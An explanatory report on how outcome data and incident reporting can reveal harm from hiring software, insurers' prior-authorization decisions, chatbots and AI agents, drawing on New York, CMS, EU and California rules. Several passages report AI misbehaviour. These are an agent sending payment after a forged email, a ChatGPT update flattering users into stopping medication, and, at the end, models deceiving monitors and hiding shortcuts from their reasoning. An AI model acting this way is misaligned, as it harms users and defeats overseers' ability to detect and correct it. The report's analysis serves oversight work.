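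### How New York measures bias in hiring software

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Each year, an employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, a measure many fair-lending teams also use, by dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the comparison group, which is always the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8, which is the usual warning level. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by posting it.

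When a hiring tool scores applicants and lets the employer choose the cut-off, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer's cut-off is much higher. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 men and 460 women score above the median, so the women's rate is 0.85 times the men's. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, about 60 will be men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67. The published ratio would look acceptable even though the interview ratio was not.

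The figures may not come from the employer that posts them. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if there are too few real decisions. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and software vendors had posted by early November 2024. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and in another every group had the same selection rate. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to share some underlying results.

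An audit that uses pooled or test data is closer to a development audit than to an outcome report. It may reveal a fault in the software, but it can't show a job applicant how a particular employer uses that software.

Missing answers about race or sex are also a problem, as they are in HMDA data. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 90 of 200 women, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. The reported ratio for women is 0.9. If those 100 were all rejected women, the true ratio would be 0.6, and if they were all selected women, it would be 1.27. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Under the worst-case assumption, which gives 0.6 in this example, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell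 to 28 percent.

### What an employer's silence can mean

In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers who organised the search found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about lower-paid work.

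The low count does not prove that employers were breaking the law, because they largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. For example, an employer that gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and the interview 30 percent needs an audit, but it would not need one for the same software if it reversed those weights.

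When no audit can be found, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might not know about the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit where nobody can find it. It might also have seen the results and decided to hide them. A missing notice has one more innocent explanation, because employers can send notices to applicants privately.

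Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the employers in their sample, 267 had job openings in New York, and 14 of those had posted an audit. The compliance rate was about 5 percent if all 267 used covered tools, and 100 percent if only those 14 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, though nobody knows whether that change made hiring fairer.

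Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers might well recommend this, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

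Gerchick and colleagues' later collection may describe results fairly similar to those of Wright and colleagues, even though 53 percent of its audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues had about 30 per report, and if each ratio has a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports will contain at least one that is.

A short annual declaration would remove much of the uncertainty. Every large employer would have to state whether it used scoring software and why any such software was exempt, so an employer that said nothing would be breaking the law. The city could then check a sample of the claimed exemptions.

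### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

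Those 32 companies were on the list because researchers had already found their audits online. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows that the city missed problems at employers that had published an audit, but it doesn't measure how many employers that published no audit should have done so.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would depend on applicants knowing that software had ranked them and that the employer owed them an audit. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance, just as the few complaints against Decatur Federal were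 a poor guide to its lending.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and more thorough reviews of posted audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Without those steps, the department has little chance of finding any widespread non-compliance.

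Enforcement may now be getting stricter. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has become more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, its commissioner for the past ten months, though this is not in itself evidence of penalties under the hiring law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

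### What health insurers first reported

The insurance reporting rule is clearer about who must report. Under prior authorization, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment, or the insurer might not pay. A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees public health insurance, requires many insurers to post their approval and denial rates for these requests every year. The first reports, covering 2025, were due by March 31, 2026.

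*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, collected figures from 14 large insurers. The table covers non-urgent requests and excludes prescription drugs.

| Type of plan | Requests denied | Range among large insurers | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans that replace standard Medicare, mostly for people over 65) | 12% | 5% to 17% | 67% |
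| Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) | 14% | 2% to 23% | 47% |
| Plans sold on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov | 18% | 3% to 25% | 43% |

The typical insurance decision took about a day. The required figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest. Insurers must list the services that need approval, but they report one denial rate for all of them together, so the figures don't show which treatments insurers refused.

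Insurers also don't have to publish the number of requests, which makes their denial rates easy to misread. Suppose insurers A and B each have a million members. A receives two million requests and denies 6 percent, while B receives one million and denies 12 percent. B's denial rate is twice as high, but each insurer has denied 120,000 requests. KFF found in earlier Medicare Advantage data that insurers that required more approvals denied a smaller share of requests.

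Because the counts are missing, KFF also had to weight its averages by membership. In the example, that method gives an average denial rate of 9 percent, although the two insurers together denied 8 percent of requests. This may partly explain why KFF's new figure for Medicare Advantage is 12 percent, when its earlier figure, based on all requests, was less than 8 percent.

Reporting counts alongside percentages is even more important for appeals. An insurer that reversed seven of ten appealed denials and one that reversed 7,000 of 10,000 would both report 70 percent. An insurer that reports zero percent may have rejected every appeal or received none. Patients also probably appeal their strongest cases, so a 67 percent reversal rate doesn't mean two-thirds of all denials were wrong.

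The reports were also hard to find. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* found that insurers did not post them in a consistent place on their websites, and KFF's researchers could not locate the marketplace figures for CVS, one of the largest insurers. In July 2026 CMS specified that a page does not count as public if people can't reach it by ordinary navigation.

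### How an overall rate hid a rise in denials

A 2024 Senate investigation shows how much a single overall rate can conceal. U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) obtained internal data from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It concentrated on post-acute care, which patients need after leaving hospital, for example to recover from a stroke or a fall. These are UnitedHealthcare's denial rates:

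| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All requests of every kind | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The denial rate for post-acute care was 10.9 percent in 2020, and most of its rise came after that. If post-acute care made up 20,000 of an insurer's million requests, a rise from 10.9 to 22.7 percent would add 2,360 denials but lift the overall denial rate by only 0.24 percentage points. Anyone watching the overall rate would probably dismiss the change as noise.

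The Subcommittee's figures imply that UnitedHealthcare issued about 26,000 post-acute denials in 2020 and 74,500 in 2022. The overall denial rate barely changed because post-acute care was a small part of the total, and perhaps also because denials fell elsewhere.

Even for a single type of care, a regulator needs the number of denials as well as the denial rate. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care rose only from about 24 to 26 percent between 2019 and 2022. But it received 57.5 percent more requests, so its denials rose 70 percent, from about 36,000 to 61,000. Its membership grew by only about 40 percent.

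An insurer could also deliberately lower its overall denial rate by requiring approval for more routine treatments and then granting nearly all of those requests. A bank can similarly lower its denial rate by recruiting applicants it is sure to approve.

High denial rates do not prove that insurers broke the rules. The health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that 13 percent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate would mean about 85,000 wrongful denials that year, but also that most denials were within the rules. The Subcommittee's figures are most useful for choosing which files to examine, as the Federal Reserve does with HMDA data.

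The inspector general has since found the same problem in other years. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports, which found that insurers denied 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 12 percent for skilled nursing. Patients appealed only 18 percent of the skilled-nursing denials, but insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. According to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the biggest insurers had some of the highest denial rates for the two more expensive kinds of care.

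### Whether a report can identify decisions made with AI

UnitedHealthcare's denials rose while it was automating its reviews. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", which they attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The Subcommittee did not establish that software caused the rise, though the timing is suggestive. It found the figures troubling whether people or software were responsible.

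In the inspector general's data, half of all skilled-nursing requests went to NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose care coordinators have used an algorithm to help decide where patients should recover. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of those requests, according to ASHE, a hospital association, compared with 11 percent where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. NaviHealth's patients may have differed from the others, and the figures don't show how much its reviewers relied on the algorithm.

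Asking insurers how many requests AI denied might not show how much software influences denials. All three insurers told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their automation could only approve requests and that people reviewed the rest. If so, each could truthfully report no AI denials, even if its reviewers nearly always followed a software recommendation. The Subcommittee found that reviewers at one or more of the companies could see the software's output in the case file, and warned that staff might feel pressure to agree with it.

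HMDA's 2018 form handles this better because it records the software's recommendation and the lender's decision in separate fields. An insurer could do the same by reporting denial rates separately for requests that software had marked for approval, marked for closer review or not assessed. If reviewers rarely departed from the software's recommendation, readers could see it without anyone having to settle whether the reviewer or the software made the decision.

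### Current laws and proposals

The main American measures differ in whether they would produce figures on outcomes at all.

| Measure | Status | Outcome figures |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In force since 2023 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by race and sex |
| CMS rule of 2024 | First reports in 2026 | Denial and appeal rates for all non-drug services together |
| CMS proposal of 2026 | Not yet final | Adds counts, denials upheld on appeal, and drugs |
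| Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act | Federal bill | Adds the number and share of requests approved or denied using technology such as AI |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Federal bill | Assessments of an algorithm's effects in use |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No regular outcome report among its main duties |

The 2026 proposal covers the same insurers as the existing rule, according to CMS's *New and Revised Prior Authorization Metrics for Non-Drug Items and Services* (2026). It would also set the denominator for each rate but would not require a breakdown by type of care. CMS is testing such a breakdown in a voluntary program for Medicare Advantage and expects to require it from 2027. However, KFF warns that the data are still several years away.

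The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, is much broader. It would cover algorithms used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit, and require independent evaluation before and after deployment. Evaluators could examine causes that a table of rates would not show. But unless regulators prescribed a standard form, companies' evaluations might be as hard to compare as New York's audits are.

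Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and maintain a risk management program. On May 14, 2026, before those duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement that moves away from assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, and that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the new law's main elements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

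The records could help an investigator who already suspects a company, but without regular reports they won't show which company to suspect. The new law does extend to finance and health care, and companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests this liability may lead companies to keep doing the assessments the law no longer requires, though the interviews with fair-lending staff give some reason to doubt this.

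State bills in New York would extend duties to employers that now avoid Local Law 144 by giving people the main role in decisions. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* notes that the bills would also let applicants sue employers and the software's developers and vendors. Lawsuits would make ignoring the law riskier, but they could make employers more reluctant to publish an unfavorable ratio.

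### Cost, confidentiality and misleading comparisons

In 2024 CMS rejected requests to make insurers disclose the software behind each decision, because it thought the value did not justify the extra work. It had earlier argued that figures for each service could overwhelm readers. KFF replied that policymakers could still use them. The three insurers gave the Senate figures for each type of facility, so at least some of the data already existed. A new standard form would still cost insurers money, particularly small ones, but reporting a dozen broad categories of care would cost less than reporting every procedure.

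Companies also fear that published figures will become evidence against them, which may be why some New York employers hid their audits. Lawmakers could promise that posting an audit would not increase an employer's liability, but this would weaken the incentive to fix the tool. A trimmed public file like HMDA's would protect sensitive details, but companies would still fear lawsuits because the file could reveal a disparity.

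The complaint that raw comparisons mislead is partly right, as it was for mortgage lenders. Insurers have different patients, and some waive review for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. Suppose an insurer denies 30 of 600 requests from reliable doctors and 80 of 400 from other doctors, an overall denial rate of 11 percent. If it waives review for the reliable doctors, its rate rises to 20 percent. The insurer looks worse, even though it has reduced paperwork and now denies 80 requests instead of 110.

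More detailed figures would solve much of this problem. Counts would clearly show the fall from 110 denials to 80, and categories of care would let analysts compare insurers on similar treatments. In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit counts for each category of service. The state published its analysis in 2026 and then banned prior authorization for many services, including some, such as physical therapy, that had many requests and high approval rates.

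## Outcome data from chatbots and AI agents

Hiring audits and insurers' denial rates count decisions that someone can record, such as whether an applicant advances or an insurer approves a treatment. A conversation with a chatbot usually ends without a decision, and the person may act on it weeks later or never. AI agents take actions, but one task can involve hundreds, and it isn't obvious which to count.

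### One conversation and one agent task

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder uses a wellness app whose chatbot runs on a model that the app's owner rents from an AI developer. Over three weeks she has 30 conversations with the chatbot, and in several it agrees that her medication is dulling her creativity. She stops taking it and is hospitalized. No message told her to stop, so a report on individual messages would probably contain nothing alarming. Someone would have to read the three weeks of conversations together to see the pattern, and they still wouldn't know that she was hospitalized.

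Developers have the same difficulty with their safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research on getting the company's model to respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

Suppose a building firm has an AI agent pay 40 invoices, which takes 200 steps. A forged email gives new bank details for one supplier, and the agent sends the money there and marks the task as complete. The failure rate is 100 percent if counted by task, 2.5 percent by invoice and 0.5 percent by step. The firm finds out two months later, when the supplier, who has never used the agent, asks for payment.

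| | Mortgage application | Wellness chatbot | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a report could count | Applications | Messages, conversations or users | Tasks, invoices or steps |
| Who first sees the harm | The lender and the applicant | The woman's family and doctors | The unpaid supplier |
| Who holds the system's record | The lender | The app's owner, and perhaps the developer | The firm or its software vendor |
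| Who knows the outcome | The lender | The hospital | The supplier, then the firm |

A mortgage lender decides on each application, knows the result and keeps the file. For chatbots and AI agents, a law could define the unit to count, such as one user in one week, but it can't make an app's owner aware that a user was hospitalized.

The deployer is still usually the better choice for a reporting duty, because it knows what it used the system for and can ask its customers what happened. The developer handles traffic from thousands of deployers and rarely learns the outcomes. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, so the duty would fall on it either way.

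### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published voluntarily in October, estimates the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. The last column multiplies those shares by the 800 million weekly users cited in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

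| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. Here too, the rate depends on the unit counted, and for psychosis or mania it is seven times as high among users as among messages.

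OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, checking its definitions with mental health experts, and searching real traffic for matching conversations. Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors can change the result substantially. Suppose 1,000 users in every million actually show signs of psychosis and the detector catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 people, and the published rate is 0.19 percent, almost twice the true rate of 0.1 percent. If it wrongly flags two in 1,000, the published rate is 0.29 percent.

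A company could therefore cut its published figure by a third just by adjusting the detector. OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives and warns that later figures may not be comparable with these.

Even a perfect detector would measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many people it harmed. Someone who was already suicidal may turn to the chatbot for help and get it. If the rate of distress among users rose next year, the chatbot might be making people worse, or a larger number of distressed people might have come to trust it. A researcher would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot to tell which was happening, but transcripts only cover users.

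The quality of the replies is closer to what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had cut by 65 percent the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the post does not give the rate before or after. Suppose a million people a week have such conversations. A 65 percent reduction could mean that the share getting a poor reply fell from 20 percent to 7 percent, which leaves 70,000 people a week with poor replies, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent, which leaves 7,000.

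The test results can't supply that missing information. In OpenAI's automated tests, the new model met the standard in 91 percent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. But the company chose cases likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Applying the standard also takes some judgment, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

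OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests of future models. That should produce regular test scores, but OpenAI did not promise in the post to publish the weekly user rates again, and one estimate isn't enough to identify a trend.

Outsiders have had to look for trends in public posts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and an analyst could have spotted the growth almost as it happened. But people who post on Reddit aren't a representative sample of users, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common such use is.

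### Studying usage without reading the chats

AI companies hold far better data than can be found on Reddit, but their chat transcripts contain a lot of private information. Privacy-preserving usage analysis finds patterns in the transcripts without staff having to read each one. Anthropic's system, Clio, sorts chats into groups using k-means clustering, then uses the Claude model to label each group.

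To group chats with k-means, software first turns each chat into a list of numbers, so that chats about similar things get similar numbers. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of center points and assigns each chat to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its chats and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Analysts can work from the groups' labels and sizes. Dropping very small groups makes it less likely that a label will identify someone.

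Unlike the fixed tables of early HMDA data, the method does not need categories chosen in advance, so it can reveal uses that the developer never expected. It is much weaker at detecting rare harms. If dangerous medical advice occurs once in 50,000 chats, a batch of a million chats would contain about 20 cases. Those cases would probably fall into a large group with a label like "questions about medication", because sound and dangerous advice on the same drug use much the same words.

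Usage analysis also doesn't cover what happens after the chat ends, and the company decides what to publish. A regulator could improve on this by requiring every company to produce the same few counts in the same way, and by checking the labels against a small sample of chats under strict confidentiality.

### Reports from the people affected

Users and their families sometimes know what happened after the chat. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences and an administrator looks for patterns across the reports. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency. It must be prepared to act on what it finds, for example by withdrawing a model version or starting an investigation. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public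 scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

Dai and colleagues' main model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, run by two US health agencies. A single report of an illness after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since people also fall ill by coincidence. The agencies therefore look for illnesses reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and later analysis of the reports indicated that the extra risk was mainly among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner.

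They contrast this with the CFPB's database of consumer complaints. The agency forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. One customer may therefore get a refund while no one examines a pattern across thousands of complaints.

An informal version of the system worked for ChatGPT in April 2025. An update had made the model flatter its users so much that it encouraged some to stop taking their medication. OpenAI did not find the problem in its tests before release, but users posted so many examples that the company withdrew the update about a week later. The flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. Posts about a fault that harmed only people taking one uncommon drug would have spread much less widely.

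A formal system has to account for some people complaining more readily than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), an earlier paper by Dai and others, offers a statistical method that assumes a limit, set in advance, on how much groups differ in their likelihood of reporting the same experience. Suppose Black applicants make up 20 percent of a bank's applicants and file half of all reports of unfair treatment. They then file four times as many reports per person as everyone else. If they are at most twice as likely to report the same experience, they must be treated unfairly at least twice as often. If they might be four times as likely to report it, the gap could come entirely from differences in reporting.

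The method also allows repeated checking. An administrator who ran an ordinary 5 percent test after every new report would eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test uses a stricter standard, so the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5 percent no matter how often the administrator checks.

A regulator can use such reports to decide where to look, but can't calculate a harm rate from them, for the same reason that drug-safety staff don't estimate one from voluntary reports. Dai and colleagues also accept that people may file false reports to damage a company, that many others may not bother to report, and that a developer can ignore the results. Agents add another problem, since the unpaid supplier in the example may never learn that software sent the money elsewhere, and so would have no reason to report an AI system.

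### Japan's surge in data breaches

Criminals who use AI to break into computer systems won't report the outcome, but a government can require their victims to. Japan makes companies report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. According to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April through June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October.

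Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September. The daily average therefore rose from about 10 to about 52, far more than chance could explain. The reports have no denominator, but that hardly matters here because the number of Japanese companies holding personal data can't have changed much in two weeks. A robotaxi company's crash count is harder to interpret because its mileage may double in a year.

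The figures also came out faster than HMDA data, which take months. The regulator released them by the end of October, and the government promised emergency countermeasures the same week.

The reports don't establish that AI caused the surge. Nippon.com's staff write that AI tools probably helped attackers in many of the cases, but the published counts don't separate those cases from the rest. Companies may also have found more old breaches because the news prompted them to check.

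Another possibility is that a few attacks produced many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey by the MM Research Institute that found breaches at companies providing cloud services to other businesses rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November. One attack that month, on a service called KARTE, affected about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received from April 1 to October 16. The institute counted only 237 cases in November, so it must have been counting something other than affected companies.

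A reporting form could ask each company which supplier the attackers entered through and what evidence, if any, pointed to AI. It could allow "unknown" as an answer to the second question. Many victims would have to choose that, because stolen data look the same whether a person or an AI agent took them.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

Most new AI laws require incident reports rather than regular reporting of rates. An incident report describes one event in enough detail to investigate it. Rates are calculated from every case in a period, including those where nothing went wrong, so they can reveal a problem that no single case would.

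The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring outcome reporting for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers supply. It doesn't require developers to file the results regularly or publish them. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. These could require every developer of a given type of system to track the same rates.

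Under *Article 73*, developers must report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts, including deaths, serious damage to health, violations of fundamental rights and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers generally have 15 days to report after they or the deployer become aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Within those limits, they must report as soon as they find that their system caused the incident or probably did.

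That causal test is a serious weakness for systems that give advice. American vehicle companies have to report a crash if the automation was on in the 30 seconds before it, whatever caused the crash. A similar rule wouldn't work for chatbots. Even if only one user in 1,000 died each year, about 15,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die in an average week, nearly all of them for unrelated reasons. So a chatbot rule needs some judgment about cause, and the company, which has the most to lose, makes that judgment first.

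The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early-warning system for harmful patterns. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial firms must report only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. But a bank can seldom recognise discrimination from one refusal, so it would usually have to compare refusal rates between groups, as HMDA analysts do, to know that it had an incident to report.

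These duties will have little effect for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The monitoring and incident articles kept their original date and formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet. Most systems on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out, the Commission still hadn't published its final incident guidance, which was due in August 2025.

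General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under a different part of the Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, and the European Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). When one company builds both the model and a high-risk system on top of it, it reports incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That should make it easier to notice similar incidents in several countries.

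California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, comes closer to requiring a regularly reported figure. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* explains that from July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. A state office will post data from the reports online.

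The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 suicidal users, and one recognises and refers 9,000 of them while the other does so for only 2,000. The second looks safer in the published data, and the first chatbot's operator could improve its figure by making the detector worse. The law also doesn't require operators to report the number of users, which would at least make it possible to calculate a rate.

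According to a California Legislature analysis, a different version of the bill included a more useful measure, the number of times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would still have needed a denominator, but it concerned the system's conduct instead of its users' distress. That version also required regular audits by an independent third party.

California has since added protections for children. Under the law described in *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor. Operators that know their users' ages could calculate separate rates for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package signed in September includes limits on chatbot sessions. If a limit splits one long chat into three, the number of conversations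 will triple without any extra use, which is a good reason to count users instead of conversations.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest AI developers and the most serious dangers. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

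| Law | What companies report | When | Does it produce a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | Nothing routinely, but they must monitor performance | In practice from December 2027 | Only if the company calculates one |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 | No |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incidents with the most powerful models | Now | No |
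| California, SB 243 | Crisis referrals and safety procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | No, only a count |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Now | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | From January 2027 | No |

### Harms too severe to wait for data

An agent can make many errors before even a short reporting deadline. Suppose 10,000 firms each use the same agent to pay 40 invoices a day, and an update causes it to misdirect one payment in 1,000. It would misdirect 400 payments a day, or 6,000 in 15 days. The firms need a limit that automatically stops the agent at signs of trouble, such as an unusual number of changed bank details, before anyone files a report.

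Outcome data would come too late to prevent a disaster that could kill thousands of people, but regulators can still collect reports of events that might lead to one. SB 53 requires developers to report some of these events as "critical safety incidents", even when nobody has been hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

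Near misses can be far more common than disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three separate safeguards to fail, and each fails in 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail about once in a million attempts, while exactly two will fail about 300 times. A regulator that received reports of those 300 near misses would have plenty of warning.

But the failures may not be independent. A model capable enough to deceive one monitor might deceive all three by the same method, and disaster could then strike without any near misses first. Developers can also report only the near misses they notice, which is harder if the model doesn't reveal what it is doing. In Google's faulty Gemini training run, for example, a growing share of the model's shortcuts went unmentioned in its reasoning. These dangers require someone to examine the model and its safeguards before release,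 and evaluators working inside the developer are better placed to do that than anyone who receives its reports.
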